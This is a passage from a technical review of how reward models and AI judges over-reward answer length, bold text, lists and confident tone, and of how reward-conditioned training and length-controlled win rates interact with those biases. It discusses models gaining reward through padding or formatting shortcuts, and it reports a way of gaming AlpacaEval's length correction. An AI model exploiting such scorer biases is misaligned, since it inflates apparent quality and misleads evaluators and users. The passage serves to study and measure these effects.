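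The researchers then took answers to 500 prompts from eight stages of a model's reinforcement learning. Among answers to the same prompt, length correlated at 0.53 with the share of presence criteria met and at −0.005 with the share of absence criteria met. This makes sense because an extra sentence can satisfy another presence criterion but can rarely undo one already met. Safety disclaimers had one of the strongest links with length, at 0.42, while criteria about style had a weak link, at 0.11.

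Comparing answers within each prompt removes differences between prompts, but reinforcement learning changed much besides length, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training, and the extra length may not have been worthwhile. AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same judges preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Although the answers came from reinforcement learning, the imbalance lies in the rubrics, so reward tokens based on rubric scores would have it too.

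### What correlations cannot show

The correlation between a feature and a reward model's scores reflects the model's response to the feature and to everything that accompanies it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a collection in which negative reviews also contain more typos. A reward model that penalizes only typos would score the negative reviews lower, and a researcher comparing averages would conclude that it penalizes negativity.

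Reber and colleagues instead measure how the score would change if only the feature changed, which they write as an average treatment effect:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $R$ is the score, $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one response with and without the feature. In the earlier linear example, this effect corresponds to $\beta$.

Researchers can approximate the two versions by asking a language model to edit a response, but the editor often also changes other things. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gave a score of −7.6 to a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos. GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing only these two versions would suggest that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But when GPT-4o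 rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel made no difference.

RATE therefore compares two rewritten versions with each other. For a response $y$ that has the feature, the estimate is

$$R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ removes the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts it back. Both versions have been through the editor, so its habitual corrections cancel out. To test this, the researchers added more and more typos to reviews that began with a vowel. The estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, as it should, while the estimates from averages and from single rewrites became increasingly wrong.

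For several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much larger when comparing averages than when using double rewriting. Reber and colleagues conclude that the apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. This is a serious objection to inferring bias from a plot of scores against length, though it doesn't show that older reward models were free of length bias. Double rewriting also assumes that the editor's side effects are the same in both directions, which is a weak point for length because an editor may add useful detail when lengthening an answer and delete some when shortening it.

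A reward model can penalise length even when its scores correlate positively with length. *One Bias After Another* reports that Skywork-Llama-8B, a recent reward model, tended to score longer responses higher on a general benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.27. In a controlled mathematics test, however, the same model penalised padding. It ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 75.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, and 67.7% when it was verbose. The benchmark and the test contain different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit the case in the linear example where a scorer penalises length and better answers tend to be longer.

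### Length and formatting in edited pairs

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on mathematics. The oldest, built on a language model called DeBERTa, chose a concise correct answer over a wrong one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. When the correct answer was verbose, its success rate rose to 83.7%. All four newer models did worse with the verbose version, and the largest drop was from 81.2% to 56.2%.

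Results differ for open-ended questions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They tested four reward models and three AI judges, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The automated scorers preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time and the structured version 89.5%.

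The structure result agrees fairly well with human opinion, although it looks extreme. People also usually preferred the lists, and the reward models conflicted with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted with it more than half the time. For the AI judges, the largest conflicts were over length and vagueness.

Across all features, the scorers disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since the two answers in a pair have nearly the same content and three people may not be enough to settle which is better. Ties could also exaggerate the gap between people and models. Most of the human studies allowed ties, and the published formula counts a tie as a failure to prefer the altered answer, while a reward model almost never gives two answers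 exactly the same score.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. Annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. On the edited pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The researchers therefore suspect that training amplifies small imbalances in the data.

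Zhang and colleagues tested formatting in more detail. They collected answers containing a pattern such as bold text, removed the pattern, and had each scorer compare the two versions. With 200 pairs per pattern, a neutral scorer should pick the original about 50% of the time, give or take 7 points. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the original won, counting ties as half a win.

| Scorer in Zhang and colleagues | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
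|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (AI judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

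Six of the seven scorers favour bold text, most of them almost every time. Win rates for emojis range from 15% to 97%. ArmoRM, which combines scores for several specific qualities, is close to neutral on lists and emojis but prefers bold text in 98% of pairs. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, favours lists more strongly than the original. These scorers date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe today's best reward models.

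Zhang and colleagues inferred human preferences from votes on the chatbot site, since people did not judge these edited pairs. The answers people preferred more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's preference for these features was typically stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. The human results are correlations, so they don't show that these features caused people to prefer an answer.

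Very little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then trained a reward model on the rest. The model showed almost no preference for lists, with a win rate of 51%. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one did not. When these pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, the win rate for lists rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised its win rate from 57.5% to 88%. A developer checking a dataset by hand could easily overlook so few examples.

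### Hedging and confident tone

Most automated scorers penalise hedging, even when the answer is right. *One Bias After Another* tested the five reward models on four sets of questions by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When the correct answer was hedged, the models ranked it above a wrong one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest of the newer models.

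Because a hedge can convey real information, the paper proposes a sensible ranking in which a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. The reward models often reversed the last two. On school mathematics questions, the four newer models scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong one in fewer than 6% of cases. The main exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions. Which wrong answer scores higher can therefore depend on the subject as well as the reward model.

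The reward models' preferences for stated confidence were also at most weakly related to whether they could pick the right answer. Researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers. A good scorer would have preferred high confidence on questions it could answer and low confidence on those it couldn't. The rank correlation between the confidence level each model preferred and its ability to pick the right answer ranged from 0.00 to 0.35.

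AI judges show a similar pattern, with more variation. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), five judges checked 2,000 answers against reference answers. Each answer had three versions, one plain, one with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that", and one with a hedge. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in plain form, 91.2% with the confident phrase and 73.7% with the hedge. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller judge, accepted 95.0%, 90.1% and 47.8%.

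Most of the judges favoured plain statements, then confident ones, then hedged ones, so confident phrases did not help. GPT-4 Turbo departed from this order when it marked answers singly, accepting slightly more of the same answers when they were hedged (88.5% against 86.5%). But when it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, hedging the correct one lowered its accuracy from 92.9% to 86.3%.

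Hedging can reverse a judge's ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons. After researchers added hedges to the start of GPT-4o's answers, that share fell to 22.8%. If a developer used such a judge to label training data, many good answers would be put in low-reward bins because they opened with a hedge.

Confident or hedged wording hardly changed how accurately human judges graded answers. Nine annotators checked 100 answers, with three people assigned to each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. However, they were checking correctness against a reference answer, so they didn't need the information in the hedge. The experiment didn't test whether people would like a hedged answer less when choosing between two, which is how many preference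 datasets are made.

Flattery is another matter of tone on which people and AI judges differ. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges preferred the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models were closer to the human rate.

Some preferences are for a whole writing style, which researchers can't add or remove with one simple edit. *One Bias After Another* measured how typical each response was of a particular language model's writing, compared with that of other models. The five reward models' scores correlated only weakly with this measure, at about 0.1 in absolute value on average, but the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. Some were positive and others negative. This evidence is again correlational, so the scores may reflect differences in quality that accompany each style.

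## Evidence from comparing conditioned models with other trained models

One way to look for a length shortcut is to train a conditioned model and a comparison model, request the top score from the conditioned model, and compare the lengths of their answers. None of the experiments below was designed to test for a shortcut, but some include both answer length and a measure of quality that doesn't come from the scorer.

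### Summaries of Reddit posts

Abadal Lloret and colleagues started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They trained two conditioned models from it in repeated rounds, as in Quark. One used special tokens for its five score bins, and the other used words from "Horrible" to "Excellent". The same reward model, trained on human choices between summaries, scored the samples for both.

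Other developers had trained the comparison model by reinforcement learning with PPO. GPT-4 chose between each conditioned model's summaries and the PPO model's on 1,000 test posts. The table also includes the version trained on GPT-3.5's free-form comments.

| Model | Average length (tokens) | Reward model score | Wins against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 31.3 | 2.89 | not tested |
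| Human-written summaries | 32.6 | 2.89 | not tested |
| Conditioned on free-form comments | 32.9 | 2.82 | 33% |
| Conditioned on worded labels | 46.1 | 3.58 | 50% |
| Quark (special tokens) | 49.4 | 3.52 | 36% |
| PPO | 67.5 | 3.38 | n/a |

Both models conditioned on the reward model's scores wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, by 48% with worded labels and 58% with Quark's special tokens. PPO's summaries were more than twice as long as the supervised model's. Longer summaries did not score higher, though. Of these three models, the one with worded labels got the highest score from the reward model and PPO got the lowest.

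GPT-4's choices suggest that the two conditioned models gained different things. The free-form version was about level with the supervised model (51% wins) and won 33% of its comparisons with PPO, so the supervised model would probably also win about a third against PPO. Quark won 36% against PPO, and with 1,000 comparisons chance could explain the difference. Quark's summaries were 18 tokens longer than the supervised model's and scored 0.63 points higher on reward, but there is little sign that GPT-4 preferred them. One would expect this if much of the gain in reward came from features that only the reward model scored highly, though length may not have been the main one.

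The worded-label model won half its comparisons, and its summaries were a little shorter than Quark's, so length can't explain its advantage over Quark. It also tied with PPO, though its summaries were about a third shorter. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer text, the tie may understate the worded-label model's quality. Results were similar on 100 news articles, a type of text the models had not trained on, with win rates of 48% for the worded-label model and 40% for Quark.

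In one published example, a longer summary is no better than a shorter one. The original post is from a Reddit user who wants advice on telling disapproving parents about a relationship. The supervised model's 26-word summary includes the request for advice. Quark's 36-word summary copies many of its words from the post and omits the request. A single example can't show how common this was.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues also capped the conditioned models' training samples at 64 tokens and discarded any that the cap cut off, partly to control length and partly because GPT-4 is biased toward longer answers. The conditioned models therefore never imitated a summary longer than 64 tokens, whereas the PPO model's summaries averaged more than that. PPO also trained on 116,000 prompts, against 19,000 for each conditioned model. The PPO model's longer summaries are therefore poor evidence that reinforcement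 learning lengthens answers more than conditioning does. The rise from 31 to 46 or 49 tokens is more informative, because it happened despite the cap.

The free-form version went through the same kind of loop and its summaries hardly grew, which suggests that repeated sampling and training don't lengthen summaries on their own. But it is not a clean control, because conditioning the model on favourable comments may have amounted to asking for short summaries. The instructions to GPT-3.5 called for summaries that covered the main points "while being as concise as possible", and many of its most favourable comments praised concision.

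### Chat answers

Abadal Lloret and colleagues ran a second comparison on chat, starting from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-3.5 sorted the model's answers into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". One conditioned model received these categories as words, while another, adapted from SteerLM, received the same judgements as numbers, such as "harmful:0, helpful:2".

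Answers conditioned on worded labels averaged about 120 tokens, close to the starting model's length, while those conditioned on numbers averaged about 160. A model trained by direct preference optimisation averaged about 240, and its average would have been higher without the 256-token limit, which more than 70% of its answers reached.

As judged by GPT-3.5, the worded-label model gave 49% more "Harmless and very helpful" answers by the end of training and half as many harmful ones. The model with numerical labels wrote longer answers but produced no more helpful ones than the starting model. Both conditioned models learned from the same judgements, so a bias in those judgements can't explain the difference in length between them. Poor training is a more likely cause, which suggests that extra length can arise without a shortcut. The numerical model's text had drifted far from the original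 model's, and one of its published answers states three times, in nearly the same words, that the user's sister is not a person living in the world.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

The win rates from GPT-4's verdicts on the summaries are ordinary ones, not adjusted for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a correction for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The ordinary win rate is the average of these probabilities.

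The correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three things:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\theta$ is the tested model's advantage over the baseline. $\Delta$ is how much longer the tested answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and $\phi$ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so lengthening an already long answer adds little. The last term accounts for difficulty: $\gamma_x$ is how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi$ is how much that difficulty affects the tested model's chances.

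After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and average the predictions:

$$\text{Length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)\big]$$

In an invented example, all instructions are equally hard, so the difficulty term drops out. The tested model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half of the instructions and 400 characters longer on the other half. The standard deviation $s$ is then 200, and $\tanh(400/200)$ is 0.96. If the regression gives $\theta = -0.4$ and $\phi = 0.63$, the model's chance of winning is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, when the lengths match, and $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.61)$, or 55%, when its answer is longer. The ordinary win rate is the average of the two, about 48%, and the length-controlled win rate is 40%.

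Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible and comparing the results with those from the standard prompt.

| Tested model | Ordinary win rate (concise, standard, detailed) | Length-controlled win rate (concise, standard, detailed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, 15.7, 24.4 | 18.2, 25.3, 30.3 |
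| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 |

The correction removed almost all the effect of the prompt for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from the request for detail. Across models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Conditioned models with a verbosity label

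*HelpSteer2* uses this measure to compare models built on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The baselines learned to imitate one of two conversation datasets: Open Assistant, which is crowd-sourced and uneven in quality, or Daring Anteater, most of which another language model wrote. For the conditioned models, a reward model first rated every response in the dataset on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. The researchers then refined one conditioned model with two rounds of SteerLM 2.0.

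| Training data and method | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate (standard error) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant, baseline | 676 | 13.9 (0.8) | 0.514 |
| Open Assistant, conditioned | 1,001 | 20.9 (1.1) | 0.571 |
| Daring Anteater, baseline | 1,514 | 32.9 (1.4) | 0.603 |
| Daring Anteater, conditioned | 1,444 | 31.1 (1.4) | 0.592 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 1,523 | 31.1 (1.4) | 0.591 |
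| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 1,472 | 29.9 (1.4) | 0.591 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1,532 | 30.7 (1.4) | 0.632 |
| Iterated preference optimisation | 1,492 | 29.2 (1.4) | 0.633 |
| PPO | 1,497 | 33.2 (1.4) | 0.563 |

With Open Assistant data, conditioning made answers 48% longer and raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 points, about five times the standard error of the difference. Some of that gain may still reflect extra detail, since Claude 2.1 gained 5 points just from being asked for more detail. But length doesn't explain the whole improvement. Conditioning also raised scores on TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to true answers among fixed options. The model doesn't write an answer, so longer answers can't raise the score. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of mostly coding problems, the win rate rose from 9.8% to 19.2%.

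The cause of the extra length is less clear. *HelpSteer2* lists its default requests to the conditioned models as 4, the maximum, for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but only 2 for complexity and verbosity. These defaults presumably apply to both datasets. The earlier HelpSteer work requested 4 for verbosity as well, but its raters rated much shorter responses. With the new ratings, requesting 2 produced better answers.

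The rating guidelines define a verbosity of 2 as average length for what the prompt asks, but the reward model learned what average means from the HelpSteer2 responses. Those had a mean verbosity of 2.00 and were more than twice as long as the Open Assistant baseline's answers, so requesting a 2 may have meant requesting much longer answers than that baseline usually gave. The Daring Anteater baseline already averaged 1,514 characters, so the same request would have changed its length little, and the conditioned model's answers were 5% shorter.

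This explanation accounts for both results without assuming any shortcut from the quality labels. It remains an inference because the ratings measure length relative to each prompt, and the two sets had different prompts. The high quality labels could also have lengthened the Open Assistant model's answers. Another run could separate the two causes by requesting the average verbosity of Open Assistant responses and changing nothing else.

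With Daring Anteater, conditioning made no clear difference to the length-controlled win rate. The fall of 1.8 points is smaller than its standard error. The score on MT Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 Turbo marks out of 10, rose from 7.96 to 8.17 even though the answers were shorter. *HelpSteer2* suggests that conditioning helped more with Open Assistant because the responses in that dataset vary more in quality. More variation would also mean more differences in length that the labels could reflect.

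*HelpSteer2*'s PPO and preference-optimised models stayed within 2% of the Daring Anteater baseline's length, whereas the PPO summaries were twice as long as the supervised model's. One difference is the reward, which *HelpSteer2* based on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but not verbosity, for PPO and iterated preference optimisation. Its PPO run also lasted only 64 steps. Whether a conditioned model writes more or less than one trained by reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend at least as much on the scorer and the amount of training as on the method.

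All these lengths come from MT Bench, while the length-controlled win rates come from AlpacaEval's simpler prompts. A model could write longer answers than its baseline on one set but not on the other.

### What the length-controlled win rate misses

The regression has no term for formatting or tone. If a conditioned model learned to put the same content into bold text and lists without adding length, the regression would not remove any advantage this gave it with the judge. That advantage could be large, since GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred bold text in Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs. The regression would also not correct for a warmer or more confident tone. Dubois and colleagues note that one could add other features to the regression, and they name lists and a judge's preference for its own writing among the known biases, but they corrected only for length.

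The correction can also penalise answers that need to be long. In the invented example, the model won more often when its answers were longer, and the regression attributed the difference to length. Perhaps those instructions called for worked steps or several options, and the longer answers were better because they supplied them. The difficulty term wouldn't fully capture this, because it describes how hard an instruction is for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes one wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. That assumption is reasonable for "How do I wrap a present neatly?", one of the AlpacaEval prompts, but less so for a request for a detailed plan.

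A uniform change in length can cause the opposite error. The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing instructions on which the tested model wrote more with instructions on which it wrote less. If the model's answers were longer by nearly the same amount every time, there would be little variation to compare, and the regression could mistake the judge's preference for length for superior quality. A safeguard in the method makes this more likely. Dubois and colleagues found that someone could game the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and keeping only the best ones whole. When they tested this with GPT-4, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on $\phi$, which reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%. The penalty makes the regression attribute what it can to the model's own advantage before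 attributing anything to length, so a conditioned model that had learned to add a paragraph to every answer could benefit.

The length-corrected estimate is also less reliable when two models' answers rarely overlap in length. GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 2,049 characters, while the Open Assistant baseline's averaged 676 on MT Bench, so the baseline's corrected win rate probably describes answers of a length it seldom wrote. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study by the company DatologyAI, reports an extreme case in which one model averaged about 30 tokens per answer to questions about images and another averaged 1,284. Their length distributions overlapped by only 2.2%, and the researchers concluded that they could not compare the two models at equal length. These models were not conditioned, but the same problem would arise for a conditioned model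 if its top label made its answers several times longer.

### Comparisons that leave length open

Other studies find that conditioned models beat their baselines, but their quality scores don't separate length from quality, and length can account for a large part of such gains. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites 2024 work by Singhal and colleagues, who trained chatbots by reinforcement learning with a reward based only on length. This training reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human feedback normally brings.

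In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) trained a model on sequences that contain a worse answer after the word "Bad" and a better one after "Good". When using the model, they supplied only "Good". They compared it with several models, including one trained with PPO and one that received simple feedback labels in front of single answers. Seventy-five people compared the models' summaries and could declare a tie.

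| Chain of Hindsight against | Accuracy | Coherence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 41.9% to 25.5% | 43.9% to 30.5% | 46.1% to 28.5% |
| Simple feedback labels | 38.4% to 26.7% | 44.6% to 32.5% | 43.8% to 29.5% |
| PPO | 38.7% to 31.8% | 47.9% to 31.6% | 49.2% to 28.9% |

In each row, the largest lead is in coverage, or how much of a post's important information the summary includes. Coverage is also the quality that extra length most easily improves, so the ratings alone can't show whether the summaries chose their content better or just contained more of it. The lead in coherence is harder to attribute to length, since extra sentences don't usually make a summary easier to read.

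Pairing answers in this way could also create a different shortcut. If the better answer in each pair tends to be longer, a model could learn to make its answer longer than the previous one. It isn't clear how that habit would affect the model's answers when the prompt contains no earlier answer, as in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Wang and colleagues also report that, on AlpacaEval alone, OpenChat won 89.5% of its comparisons against an older OpenAI model when trained with the source labels and 79.1% when trained without them. These win rates are not adjusted for length because they predate AlpacaEval's length correction. The labels could have raised them by making the model more like GPT-4 in accuracy, in typical answer length, or in both.

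Multiple-choice exams avoid that problem, and OpenChat averaged 36.4% on a set of them, slightly above the 35.0% of the model it started from. Vicuna, which learned from similar conversations without source labels, averaged 20.7%. That is close to guessing, and may reflect trouble with the answer format rather than lost knowledge. This suggests that OpenChat's training did no damage, but it doesn't explain the extra wins on AlpacaEval.

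Recent work has moved from grades to written feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats the worded labels of Abadal Lloret and colleagues and the free-form comments of Luo and colleagues as one line of research, and warns that models trained this way may follow incorrect critiques. If so, a comment that praised a padded answer as thorough could teach a model to pad. Much of the testing behind Luo and colleagues' results used mathematics, where padding can't correct a wrong answer but longer reasoning can, so a gain in accuracy doesn't rule out an effect of length.

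## Evidence from changing the requested score

In a score sweep, researchers give one conditioned model the same prompts with different requested scores and measure how its answers change. The weights and prompts stay the same, so any systematic difference must come from the requested score. Separately trained models usually differ in other ways too. In the Reddit experiments, for example, the PPO model trained on six times as many prompts as the conditioned models and did not share their 64-token cap.

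A sweep over requested scores misses any change that affects all scores alike. If training doubled the length of answers under both the top and bottom tokens, the sweep would not reveal the increase. The sweep also measures the token's total effect, so longer answers under the top token don't show a shortcut unless the comparison holds quality fixed.

*Improving Image Captioning with Control Signal of Sentence Quality* (2022) compared captions that a model wrote at different requested quality levels. Captions requested at higher levels scored better on most quality metrics. Two more recent sweeps of the requested score, one on a chat model and one on code, give more evidence about length.

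### Reward-augmented DPO

The chat sweep comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. Their method adds target scores to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

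Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to departures from that copy. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss for pairs, with a log ratio of probabilities in place of the score. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

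The DPO loss doesn't account for how good the two answers are. If a judge scores them 9 and 8 out of 10, DPO still trains the model away from the answer that scored 8. If the scores are 1 and 0, it trains the model towards the answer that scored 1.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore turn each pair into two, each with a target score $g$ in the prompt. They define an answer's fit to the target as

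$$R(x,y,g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $r$ is the judge's score. With a target of 9, the answer that scored 9 fits perfectly and the other one misses by a point, so the 9 is the preferred answer. With a target of 8, the order reverses. The dataset doubles in size, and ordinary DPO then runs on it with the target as part of the prompt.

The scores came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10. The reward token is a sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) that gives the model a target overall score on the same scale. During training, the target is the score of one of the two answers, and in use it is always 10.

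Relabelling forces the model to use the target score because each pair appears once in each order. A model that ignored the target could not bring its average loss below log 2 (about 0.69), the loss from having no preference. If GPT-4 gave a longer answer 9 and a shorter one 8, the model learns to favour the longer answer when the target is 9 and the shorter one when it is 8. Ordinary DPO would push it towards the longer answer in both cases.

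Under certain assumptions about the data, the gap between a model trained with this method and the best possible model provably shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. But "best" means closest to the requested score, and in practice a judge supplies the scores, so more data would not remove the judge's bias.

### The Qwen2-7B sweep

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, in this way and requested three different scores on AlpacaEval. As a control, they requested a score of 10 from a version trained with ordinary DPO, without target scores.

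| Win rate on AlpacaEval | Target 10 | Target 8 | Target 6 | Ordinary DPO, target 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled | 31.2 | 28.7 | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Raw | 27.6 | 25.6 | 18.9 | 20.8 |

Raising the requested score from 6 to 10 increases the length-controlled rate, which estimates the result at equal length, by 5.6 points. *HelpSteer2* reported standard errors of 1.4 points for similar rates on this benchmark, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The 2.5-point increase from 8 to 10 is less certain.

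Length could explain part of the gain when the requested score rises from 6 to 8. The raw rate rises by 6.7 points, but the length-controlled rate rises by only 3.1, so controlling for length removes more than half of the gain. From 8 to 10, the raw rate rises by 2.0 points and the length-controlled rate by 2.5, which gives no sign that extra length helped.

The answers at target 6 were probably shorter than those at targets 8 and 10. The paper gives an average length only for target 10, but the gap between corrected and raw rates provides indirect evidence. In the main results, the corrected rate was above the raw rate for all ten models whose answers averaged under 1,900 characters, and below it for the five that averaged over 2,000. For the model tested at several targets, the corrected rate is 3.6 points above the raw rate at target 10, 3.1 at target 8 and 6.7 at target 6, which suggests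 similar lengths at 8 and 10 and shorter answers at 6. However, the gap also depends on which answers were long and how often the model won.

Some of the effect doesn't come from training on scores. The control, ordinary DPO, had a length-controlled rate of 21.5 with its usual prompt and 24.4 when the prompt asked for a 10. A language model already associates "10 out of 10" with high quality, so asking for a 10 may improve its answers or change their style. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not test the control with prompts asking for an 8 or a 6, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between requested scores this effect explains.

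The win rates are also not an independent measure of quality, because GPT-4 scored the training answers and the closely related GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval. If both favour bold text or a confident tone, the trained model could win more often by learning to write that way, and the length correction would not remove the gain.

### Why the other models gained different amounts of length

The same data affected length very differently in other models. The table compares reward-augmented DPO with ordinary DPO from the same starting model. Academic scores are averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

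| Starting model | Average characters, ordinary DPO to reward-augmented | Length-controlled gain | Raw gain | Academic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 1,797 to 1,789 | 9.7 | 8.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,053 to 2,006 | 2.5 | 5.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,464 to 1,872 | 8.6 | 19.5 | +0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,643 to 2,270 | 7.2 | 11.4 | −0.3 |
| SPPO | 1,544 to 2,543 | 8.2 | 25.8 | +0.8 |

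For Qwen2-7B, average length can't explain the gain because it hardly changed. For Gemma-2-9B, answers were 28% longer than with ordinary DPO, and correcting for length removes more than half of the raw gain. Part of that 28% arises because ordinary DPO had shortened Gemma's answers from 1,572 characters. Compared with the original Gemma model, reward-augmented DPO made answers 19% longer and raised the raw rate by 17.0 points and the corrected rate by 10.1 points.

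The effect is largest for SPPO, a Gemma model that had already trained on UltraFeedback with another preference method. Its answers became 65% longer than after ordinary DPO. All five models learned from the same GPT-4 scores, so answer length depends on the starting model as well as the scorer's bias, perhaps because some models already write answers about as long as the ones GPT-4 scored highly.

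Average answer length doesn't fully show how much a model gains from longer answers. Llama's raw gain is more than twice its length-corrected gain, although its answers became slightly shorter on average. The correction depends on which answers were longer than the baseline's, so a model can gain from longer answers on some prompts while its average length stays flat. The change in length also depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B's answers were 16% longer with reward-augmented DPO than with ordinary DPO.

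The academic scores barely moved, so they provide little independent evidence of better quality. The AlpacaEval gains may still reflect more than style, because an answer can become clearer or more complete without the model knowing more.

Further experiments rule out the doubled dataset as the main cause. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues used only half of the prompts, which kept the dataset at its original size, Qwen2-7B still reached a length-controlled rate of 29.6. Rescaling the scores to 1–5 gave 29.9, and rescaling them to 1–100 gave 31.8. Relabelling with scores derived from the ordinary DPO model's own probabilities gave 32.6, so the method doesn't need scores from a judge.

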